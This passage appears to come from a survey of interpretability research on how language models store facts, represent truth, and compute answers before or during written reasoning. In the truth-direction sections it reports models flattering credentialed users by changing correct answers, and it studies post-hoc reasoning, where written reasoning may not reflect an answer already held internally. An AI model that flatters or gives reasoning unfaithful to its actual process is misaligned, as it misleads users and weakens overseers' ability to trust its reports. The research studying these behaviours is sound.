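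Meng and colleagues went on to change the fact in the weights. They treated one matrix W in a feed-forward block as a memory that turns a key k, which identifies the subject, into a value that describes it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they found a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" and replaced W with

W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as intended. The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text and limits the disturbance to other memories. The method, called ROME, succeeded on 99.8% of 10,000 test facts. But ordinary retraining of a single layer succeeded on 99.6%, so a successful edit is by itself only weak evidence of where the model had stored the original fact.

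In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best at the layer where tracing locates a fact, as they should if tracing finds the layer that stores the fact. For 652 facts in GPT-J, they compared the traced effect at each layer with the success of a ROME edit there. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the default for such edits, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

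Edits succeeded almost completely at every layer but the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation, even when the goal was to make the model give the right answer from a noisy subject, which is nearly what tracing itself does.

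Hase and colleagues' explanation is that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. On this account, editing finds a place where changing the weights will alter the answer, while tracing finds activations that carry the answer in a normal run. They still accept the tracing result as evidence about activations, but their work shows that successful edits do not provide the support for it that they seemed to.

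### Relations as linear maps

If the name position holds many attributes at once, later layers need a way to pick out one kind. The sport read-out suggests that a linear map might be enough. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this for 47 relations, including the instrument a musician plays, the colour of a fruit and the gender a model associates with a job. With s for the activation at the subject and o for the final activation that produces the answer, they approximated the model's computation as

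o ≈ βWs + b

W is the Jacobian of the model itself, averaged over eight examples of the relation, so it wasn't fitted to a list of right answers. It measures how much each entry of o changes when each entry of s changes slightly. The vector b is a constant offset for the relation, and β is a number above 1 that corrects for the averaged W understating the size of the changes.

Hernandez and colleagues tested each map by applying it to new subjects and checking whether the result gave the same first token as the full model. They report that in GPT-J, the maps agreed with the model for most subjects in 48% of the relations. The maps did poorly for other relations, such as a company's chief executive or the task that a tool performs. The test included only facts that the model got right, so missing knowledge can't explain these failures. A plausible reason is that a linear map works better when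 many subjects share a few attributes, as with sports, than when nearly every subject has its own.

Applying the same method to the subject's raw token vectors, before any layer had worked on them, gave much worse results. So the maps depend on the lookup and don't merely exploit the spelling of the name. They can also run backwards. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, one takes the output o′ for a guitarist such as Cat Stevens and adds

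Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

to the activation at "Miles Davis". (In practice, they used an approximate inverse that ignores the weakest directions.) Edits of this kind could control the model's answers, which is the evidence of use that explicit representation requires. But it covers only about half the relations, and a model can evidently recall a fact perfectly well without encoding it in this form.

### Answers as sums

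*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) finds that several independent mechanisms each add to the scores of possible answers, and that the right answer scores highest because more than one of them raises its score. This is less tidy than the account so far, in which the last position acts like a query that selects one attribute from the subject.

Their example is "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads respond to the subject and bring forward what the model has stored about the Colosseum, whatever the question. Others respond to the relation and raise the scores of countries in general. With made-up numbers:

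| Answer | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Rome | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Neither contribution is enough to choose Italy. The subject leaves it tied with Rome, and the relation leaves it tied with France.

This makes recall harder to study, because the model can still produce the answer when any one contribution is removed. It also means there may be no single activation before the final sum that identifies "Italy" as the answer, even though the model reliably produces it.

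### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Llama 2 represents quantities such as location and date on a scale. They trained linear probes on its activations to predict the latitude and longitude of named places and the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines. The probes recovered recognizable maps and timelines, but they fit places across the world much more closely than places within New York City.

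The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. R² for longitude can be high even if a model represents only which country each city is in. For example, suppose two cities in one country are at longitudes 10 and 14, and two in another are at 50 and 54. A regression can use the country alone to predict 12 for the first pair and 52 for the second, which is off by 2 degrees for every city. The squared errors add up to 16, against a total squared variation of 1,616, so R² is 0.99.

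A regression can therefore produce a map even if the model doesn't have one. One check is to fit the probe without any places from one country, then test whether it can still locate them. To show that the model uses these positions, a researcher would also have to shift an activation in the probe's eastward direction and find that the model's answers about distances, time zones and neighbouring cities change accordingly. The maps of Hernandez and colleagues have an advantage here because they come from the model's own computation, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark supplied the coordinates themselves.

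### Knowledge missing from the answers

If facts are in the activations, a model might hold some that never reach its answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) gave a testable definition of this hidden knowledge. For each question, they collect right and wrong answers and measure how often a score ranks a right answer above a wrong one. A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its activations does this more often than any score computed from its output probabilities.

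Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions on four relations that are hard to guess: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label and a book's author. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2) each generated 1,000 answers per question, and another language model graded them. When the right answer wasn't among them, the researchers added it. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions. The output scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when prompted to judge whether the answer is correct.

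One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's scores show how the measure works:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
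| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The writing probability ranks the right answer higher in three pairs, the "True" score in five, and the probe in all eight. The probe still gives every answer less than a 50% chance of being right, so "perfect knowledge" here means only that every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

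The probe beat the best output score for every model and every relation, by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, it ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

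The design rules out the simple explanation that the probe detects only whether a model is unsure. Such a probe could separate right answers from wrong ones across different questions, because models are less sure of some questions than others, but it would be much worse at ranking answers to the same question. The comparison isn't quite even, since the probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions about the same four relations and the output scores had no such training. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible output score, and Gekhman and colleagues tried only three.

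Recognizing an answer is also different from recalling it. The probe reads the activations after "Volvo Buses" has appeared in the input, so its success doesn't show that the model's activations represented "Volvo Buses" when it was about to write "BMW". One can look for that by applying a relation's linear map at each layer before any answer appears. Hernandez and colleagues report that this can reveal attributes that the model never outputs.

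It is also unclear what the probe detects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) compared correct answers with errors that come from a strong association with the subject, and damaged activations layer by layer to see which ones each kind of answer depends on. The same components mattered for both. It concludes that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and much less whether what it recalls is right. If so, a probe should struggle with errors like "BMW" for the B58. Gekhman and colleagues' probe got that one right, but one example isn't enough to show what the probe detects. The same uncertainty applies to probes for the truth of statements in general.

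*Structured but Silent* (2026) interprets such results as a sign that writing an answer can drop or distort information held in the activations. That fits the B58 case, where Gemma almost never writes "Volvo Buses" but gives it a 0.980 chance of being true when asked. Asking for a judgement gave the best of the three output scores in every test, and it accounts for most of the difference between Llama's small gap and the larger ones. Some of this knowledge is therefore missing from written answers but appears when the model is asked whether an answer is true. For the rest, a probe can decode the knowledge, but the evidence doesn't show whether any part of the model ever uses it.

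## The truth of statements

The probe that ranked "Volvo Buses" above "BMW" as the maker of the Volvo B58 had learned from labelled answers to four kinds of question. Several research groups have looked for something more general: one direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones, whatever they are about. A "truth direction" of this kind could track any of three things:

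- whether the statement is true
- whether the model treats it as true
- whether it is plausible, or the sort of thing people commonly say

Truth, plausibility and what the model treats as true are hard to tell apart because they usually agree. Plausibility differs from truth in popular myths and in statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", which is true but rarely said. To separate truth from what the model treats as true, we need statements the model gets wrong. For example, when asked about the B58, Gemma judged the wrong answer "BMW" very likely to be correct. A probe that tracks what Gemma treats as true should label that answer "true", and the researcher would count this as an error by the probe.

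### The difference between two averages

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran simple, uncontroversial statements through three sizes of Llama 2. They first used activation patching to find where the models might represent a statement's truth value. Replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" in "The city of Chicago is in Canada" makes the statement true, so they copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and checked which ones changed the model's answer. The ones that did were at the city's name, the end of the statement and the end of the whole prompt. The name positions probably encode the city, and the last position already encodes the answer "TRUE" or "FALSE", which leaves the end of the statement as the likely place for the truth value.

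Their method subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, with the reading p = σ(θ · x)

A fitted probe would often classify statements better than the difference between the class averages, but its direction can differ from the one the model uses for truth. Suppose a model adds (1, 0) to the activation for a true statement and subtracts it for a false one, and also adds or subtracts (2, 2) depending on an unrelated property. The activations are then (3, 2) and (−1, −2) for true statements, and (1, 2) and (−3, −2) for false ones. The averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference recovers the model's truth direction, although it misclassifies two of the four statements. A fitted probe would choose (1, −1), which classifies all four correctly, but pushing an activation along (1, −1) would also change the unrelated property. To classify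 new statements of the same type, Marks and Tegmark use σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x), where θ is the difference between the averages and Σ measures how activations vary around them. This corrects for the overlap between the two directions, and θ can still be used for interventions.

In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y", "x is smaller than y") were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. To test whether the probes merely detect plausible text, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on 10,000 non-factual passages that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These did well on the Spanish statements, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, but worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, such as negations. For example, the country to which Llama assigns the highest probability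 after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. Truth directions therefore represent more than plausibility. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't separate truth from common belief, because their statements are all uncontroversial.

They also added θ to the activations for false Spanish statements, or subtracted it for true ones, and measured how far the model's verdict moved. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model judged false statements true as confidently as it does true statements, or the reverse.

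| Direction from | Llama 2 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | Llama 2 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations, fitted probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The direction in the last row comes from text with no truth value, yet it still moved the smaller model's output on false statements most of the way to "TRUE". Marks and Tegmark suggest this happens because truth and probability are so strongly correlated in the Spanish statements. If so, part of the effect in the other rows could also come from plausibility.

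### Truth without labels

A difference of means needs someone to label the statements, so it can't be trained on questions that people can't answer or get wrong themselves. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels. It takes yes–no questions and makes two texts from each, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". It subtracts the average activation of each group, to remove the obvious difference between the two words, and then fits a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true. With p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, the probe minimizes the average of

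(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss is lowest when the readings for a statement and its negation sum to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also minimize this term, so the second term favors confident readings. The total loss is 0.01 for readings of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.13 for 0.9 and 0.8, which treat both the statement and its negation as true.

Over ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. CCS's advantage over the models' own answers was larger when Burns and colleagues misled the model by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of the UnifiedQA model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.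 This suggests that CCS can find something closer to what the model represents as true than to the answer it will output.

These scores slightly overstate CCS's accuracy. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS doesn't identify which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues counted whichever labelling was more accurate, which makes 50% the lowest possible score. On GPT-J, the only one of these models with the same basic design as ChatGPT, CCS reached 61.7%.

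The deeper problem is that truth isn't the only property that meets the condition. Suppose each question comes with a quiz contestant's guess. Exactly one of "Yes" and "No" agrees with the guess, so a probe that outputs 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement has a loss of zero, even if the contestant is always wrong. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives other examples, such as being believed by most Westerners, and notes that *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) makes a similar argument. The property CCS finds depends on which one stands out most in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, the wording, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

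### Why "not" can reverse a reading

Training probes on labeled statements doesn't solve this problem either. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes with hidden layers on true and false statements, none of which contained a negation. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, by Levinstein and Herrmann, then tested these probes on negated statements. Herrmann and Levinstein later reported that accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. CCS was also fragile under negation.

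A probe trained only on sentences like "Paris is in France" can succeed by detecting that Paris and France are closely associated. The association is just as strong in "Paris is not in France", even though that sentence is false.

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) replied that truth occupies at least two dimensions. One direction, g, separates true from false in every sentence, and another, q, does so in affirmative sentences but reverses in negated ones. We can write the activation as

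h ≈ c + t g + t s q

where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, s is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one, and c is the average for that type of sentence. The difference between true and false averages is 2(g + q) for affirmative sentences and 2(g − q) for negated ones. If g and q are at right angles, the dot product of these two differences is 4(|g|² − |q|²). A probe trained on affirmative sentences therefore works on negated ones if g is longer than q, gives no information if they are equally long, and gets everything backwards if q is longer. Training on equal numbers of both cancels q and leaves g.

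*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found all three cases in one model by probing every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, q accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and g for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third, and by the middle layers g dominated. Consistent with this, probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUC close to 0 on negated statements in layers 4 to 10, but worked in the middle layers. (AUC is the chance that a random true statement gets a higher reading than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfectly backwards.) Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in Llama 2 13B, where the directions for statements and their negations started out opposite, became perpendicular and ended up aligned.

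So a probe can fail on negation because the researcher chose too early a layer or trained on only one kind of sentence. The result can also depend on the model. In Llama 2 13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences, but in the 70B model they separated in a common direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that success on negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. Poulis and colleagues report that that paper's probes transferred well across simple logical changes but less well to broader question sets.

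### Rewording, typos and translation

To test the effect of changed wording, researchers can train a probe on the original statements and apply it to reworded ones, which shows whether the probe is reliable. They can also train a new probe on the reworded statements, which shows whether the activations still separate true statements from false ones at all.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes using ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families and four datasets. They altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order, negation, or machine translation into French and Spanish. On a set of simple true–false statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96 before any alteration. The AUC fell as the altered text became less like ordinary text, measured by how low a probability the model assigned to it.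 Translation lowered the AUC more than this measure would predict. Negation did not lower it, which supports the view that the failures on negation came from the trained probes.

Haller and colleagues summarize the decline as a slope, where a more negative number means that AUC falls faster as text becomes less probable. The slope for Llama 3.1 8B was about −0.45 on the simple statements and −1.76 on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. On the simple statements, other models ranged from −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B. The largest model did worst, which is surprising because truth directions transferred better in larger models in Marks and Tegmark's tests. The slopes can be used to compare models, but not to work out how much a typo lowers AUC. A slope can also be flat because the probe's AUC was low to begin with, so Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B, which started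 at 0.59, out of their comparison of model sizes.

They conclude that the models' knowledge is tied to familiar wording. That may be right, but some of the alterations could have removed information the models needed. A typo in a city's name can make it unclear which city the sentence is about, and machine translation introduces mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B also became worse at judging the altered statements when asked directly, with a steeper slope (−0.64) than the probes. A direction that tracks what the model treats as true should deteriorate along with the model's judgement. Haller and colleagues found a similar decline on questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form, but this doesn't show that it could still answer the altered versions.

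The largest reported drop comes from a probe that stayed fixed. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained an "honesty direction" on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and tested it on 106 held-out questions in three rewordings. AUC fell from at least 0.9997 to these values:

| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Translated and back |
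|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.587 | 0.593 | 0.579 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.552 | 0.554 | 0.548 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.529 | 0.530 | 0.524 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.553 | 0.562 | 0.544 |

The rewording kept the meaning, so the direction must have depended on the original phrasing. But the study used models with extra training on wrong answers, so the result may not apply to truth directions in ordinary models. A near-perfect score on the original questions is also a reason to suspect that the direction tracked something easier to detect than truth.

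*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a much milder result. Its probe for correct answers kept an AUC of 0.926 on paraphrased answers to new questions, a loss of about 7%. But the paraphrases only added a phrase such as "To be precise" or "Simply put" before the original answer, so the answer itself hardly changed. A better test would give ordinary models natural rewordings written by people and check that the models still judge each one correctly.

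*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that unfamiliar, synthetic material generally disturbs a model's truth judgements more than well-known fiction does, especially in the answers it gives. But Haller and colleagues found no simple benefit from familiarity when they compared exam topics. Probe performance remained strong for sociology and marketing but could drop sharply for school history, even though the history text was more predictable to the models.

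### Other kinds of truth

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a truth direction found with one kind of truth also works for others. They wrote statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic or within a work of fiction, and added descriptions of behaviour that most people would call ethical or unethical. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these five kinds worked well on the other four.

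The same probes almost completely failed to detect flattery. Ying and colleagues collected science questions on which the model changed its answer after a user with impressive credentials stated a different one. If the model still treated its original answer as true, a truth direction should have marked the new one as false, but AUC was only about 0.55. The model may have come to treat the user's answer as true, or the direction may track something narrower than what the model treats as true. Chat training seems to contribute to the failure. Probes trained on factual, logical, fictional and definitional statements detected flattery with an AUC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version.

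The probes also failed when a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement went against the user's request. A probe trained on this case mostly confused true with false in other cases, with an AUC of about 0.28.

A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence of a general truth direction alongside more specialized ones, but it doesn't follow that the model has one general feature.

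If the truth of statements about cities varied along one direction and that of moral judgements along another at right angles to it, the sum of the two directions would separate true from false statements in both domains, even if the domains shared no representation of truth. Ying and colleagues' interventions give some reason to doubt that the general direction represents something shared. Pushing activations along the specialized directions made the model more confident in correct answers, but pushing along the general one made its performance slightly worse.

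Truth directions also weaken when judging a statement takes several steps. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities, which the model can judge by checking each city separately, had an AUC of 0.57 on the longer lists. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations still held some information about truth, in a different form. In arithmetic, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Poulis and colleagues didn't check how well the model itself judged these statements, so it may have been unsure of the answers.

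Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Adding the question also helped some probes transfer. Those trained on two-step arithmetic then reached an average AUC of 0.96 on simple facts.

### When a truth reading would count as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein argue, against some sceptics, that a language model trained only to predict the next token could still have beliefs, because what training rewards is different from how the model succeeds. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for reproducing, and people still track the truth about many things because doing so helped. Whether a model does something similar is an empirical question, and they propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, for calling one of its representations a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

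To be accurate, a probe's readings must be mostly right about statements the model should know to be true or false. There is strong evidence that they are, since probes in suitable layers separate simple true and false statements almost perfectly. But a test needs settled facts to have reliable labels, and truth and common belief generally agree on settled facts, so high accuracy doesn't show which of the two a probe detects.

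To be coherent, the readings must respect logic and stay the same when only the wording changes. The results on logic are fairly good. In the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on single statements about cities also works on their negations and on two such statements joined by "and". The evidence on wording is much weaker, because the severe failures involve unusual models or damaged text and the only success involves trivial paraphrases.

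A representation is uniform if one method of reading it works across subjects. Transfer between Ying and colleagues' five kinds of truth is evidence for uniformity, but the results on flattery, counting and longer arithmetic are evidence against it. Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity mainly for practical reasons. A model that tracked truth differently in each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but we couldn't use a method that worked for cities to find out what it believes about medicine.

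Use is the condition with the least support. It resembles Harding's criterion of the same name, but it is harder to test because a belief can affect almost anything a model does. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. If someone shifted its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then chose the newspaper, it would be using the representation as a belief. Marks and Tegmark's edits changed the model's answer only when the prompt asked whether a statement was true or false, but a representation could control that answer without affecting any other decision.

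## Internal states while a model writes out its reasoning

A model that writes "3 + 4 = 7" before it answers can read the 7 back from its own text. A 7 in its activations can therefore mean different things, depending on when it is there:

- **Before.** The result is readable before the model starts writing its reasoning, so the model may have worked it out while processing the question.
- **During.** The result becomes readable after the writing has begun but before the result itself appears in the text.
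- **After.** The result is readable at positions that follow its own token.

The last case is weak evidence of any calculation, because a probe may be detecting a token already in the text. The middle case can also be trivial. The forward pass that writes "7" has to end with 7 as a high-scoring token, so the last layers at that position will contain it however the model arrived at it. Results that become readable earlier than that are more informative.

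### Results that are ready before the writing

In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave language models small sets of equations such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The model copies out the equations, fills in "B = 5" and ends with "A = 6". They trained a linear probe for each variable at every layer and token position on 10,000 problems and tested it on another 2,000. They counted a value as settled at the first position where some layer's probe was more than 90% accurate.

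In Qwen2.5-7B, probes could read B with 99.7% accuracy before the model began writing, while the best probe for A reached 54.7%. Accuracy for A passed 90% while the model was copying out "A = 1 + B" for the second time, after it had written "B = 5" and two equations before it wrote "A = 6". B is therefore an example of the "before" case and A of the "during" case.

The same division appeared at all five levels of difficulty. The model settled values before writing if they needed at most one addition, and during writing if they needed more. The order of the equations doesn't fully explain this. In "A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A; B = ?" the model could have worked out both values as it read, but the best early probe for B reached only 52.1% accuracy, and the best for a value that needed three additions reached 25.1%. Most of the other models that Kudo and colleagues tested, from the Qwen, Yi, Llama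 and Mistral families, behaved similarly on the problem with A and B. The exception was Llama 3.2 3B, for which the early probe for B reached 86.5%.

The probes for B could be adding the digits themselves, although the same kind of probe did much worse on A, which is also a sum of digits in the question (1 + 2 + 3). Either the three digits are rarely all available at one position, or the probes aren't doing the arithmetic.

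Some problems included an equation that the answer didn't depend on, such as "C = 4 + 5". The question comes last, so nothing up to that equation shows that C is irrelevant, and a probe could read C there with 99.1% accuracy. Once the model began writing, no probe for C did better than 34.5%. The model seems to compute values before the question shows which ones are needed, then stop representing the ones that aren't.

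To test whether the early values affect the final answer, Kudo and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B's activations for "B = 2 + 3" with activations from "B = 2 + 4". The answer always changed when they did this where the probes for B were accurate, and never changed when they did it where the probes were inaccurate. But a copied activation may carry the new digit, 4, as well as the new sum, 6, so the model could have used the changed equation and redone the addition in its written reasoning.

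They then made the same replacement but forced the model to continue from the original written steps. The answer now agreed with the written steps every time. The early value affects what the model writes, but when the two disagree, the answer depends on the text, at least on these problems.

On questions that a model can answer without any working, the final answer may itself be ready in advance. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for it at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They used five chat models, Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion, on four kinds of yes–no question:

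- whether a sentence about a historical event contains an anachronism
- whether an action is socially acceptable
- whether a sentence about sport is plausible
- whether a conclusion about the order of three objects follows from the premises

The probe was a difference of means. It was fitted to the answers the model went on to give, right or wrong, on 500 questions per task and tested on another 500. The order of the options was random, so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting the letter A or B. AUC was at least 0.988 for anachronisms and social questions, between 0.81 and 0.96 for sport, and between 0.69 and 0.88 for logical deduction. It was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

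Cox and colleagues also removed the reasoning from 50 correct responses per task, putting an ellipsis in its place, or replaced it with a slightly altered version that implied the wrong answer. The results for Gemma 2 9B were:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUC | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
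| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Social acceptability | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |

The model hardly needs written reasoning to answer questions about anachronisms, but faulty reasoning still changes most of its answers. Written reasoning can therefore override an answer the model had ready in advance, as it does with the equations.

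Part of the 52% for sport must come from the ellipsis, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks that a predictable answer isn't always a settled one. When Cox and colleagues asked for an answer without reasoning, Gemma got 22.2% of the sport questions wrong. Even if reasoning had corrected all of these errors, only about a quarter of its correct answers would have changed.

A high AUC could also reflect the wording of the questions. One anachronism question describes a soldier speaking into his iPhone at Iwo Jima, and a classifier that detected only mentions of modern gadgets might do well on such questions. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained only on the question text would show how much the activations add.

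Steering gives some evidence that the probe's direction affects the model's answers. Cox and colleagues added multiples of this direction to the activation at every token after the prompt, aiming to change answers that had been correct. For comparison, they did the same with random directions of equal length at right angles to the probe's. Strong pushes in a random direction changed about half the answers, as guessing would on a yes–no question. The probe's direction changed more answers than the random ones in every combination of model and task. The gap was widest in the 7- and 9-billion-parameter models, because random pushes affected them less.

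The steered models also wrote reasoning that supported their changed answers. One wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that a sentence about him shooting a free throw was plausible. Others gave correct premises and then drew the opposite conclusion. But a judge model (GPT-5-mini) classified 108 of 200 randomly sampled changed answers as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, which suggests that steering often just damaged the reasoning. Steering also continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may have directly affected whether the model wrote "yes" or "no". Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have edited a decision made before the reasoning.

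These results don't show that models decide the answers to hard problems before they reason. The probes were weakest on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped most, and even those problems involve only three objects and two possible answers. Cox and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length. The probes' AUC on this model exceeded 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering changed its answers little more than random pushes did. The results on equations are a better guide to proofs and long calculations. In the equation experiments, the final value was not settled until the model had written most of the steps.

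### What activations record as the reasoning goes on

A model partway through its reasoning might also represent where it is in the solution, whether it is heading toward a correct answer, and which steps it will need later. Probe results need to be compared with what can be predicted from the text alone, because a good reader could often work out the same things from the written steps.

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, tested whether a model's activations reveal which step it has reached. They had three versions of Llama 3.1 8B solve school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark in steps labelled "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on. They then trained linear probes on the activation just before each label. The probes identified the first step with over 99% accuracy at every layer. For the fifth step, accuracy was between 58% and 77% at layer 0 and passed 90%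 only after layer 6.

These probes probably don't detect progress in the reasoning. To write "Step 3:", a model needs the number 3, which it can get from "Step 2:" earlier in the text. It would need the same number even if the first two steps were nonsense. The result for the first step is especially uninformative, because the activation before "Step 1:" precedes any written reasoning.

Sun and colleagues argue that the probes detect more than the format. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels averaged only 59%, which shows that the probes can't fit arbitrary labels, but doesn't show which real property they detect. A better test let the model choose its own format. The original probes still reached at least 84% at their best layers when applied to paragraphs, lines, sentences and list items without step labels. They also worked on harder maths problems and on exam questions in other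 subjects.

So the probes aren't just detecting the numeral in the label. But paragraphs and list items still come in order, and the third usually starts further into the text than the second, so none of these checks holds position fixed. One could lengthen the early steps so that step 3 begins where step 5 normally would, start the numbering at 11, or insert steps that repeat earlier work. The first two changes should not affect a probe that tracks progress, and its output should not advance on the repeated steps.

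The activations also predict whether the final answer will be right. A classifier using the activation just before the final answer and the change since the last step had an average AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.765 for logit-lens measures and 0.649 for the number of steps alone. When the right and wrong solutions had similar lengths, the AUC was still 0.847. Activations from the first two or three steps reached only 0.61 to 0.63.

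However, the solution is nearly complete when the classifier makes its prediction, and it may contain a visible mistake. The number of steps captures little of that text, so a fairer comparison would be with a classifier that reads the solution. The signal also depends heavily on the kind of problem. The same classifier's AUC was 0.73 on harder maths, 0.64 on exam questions, and 0.60 on GSM8K itself when the model chose its own format.

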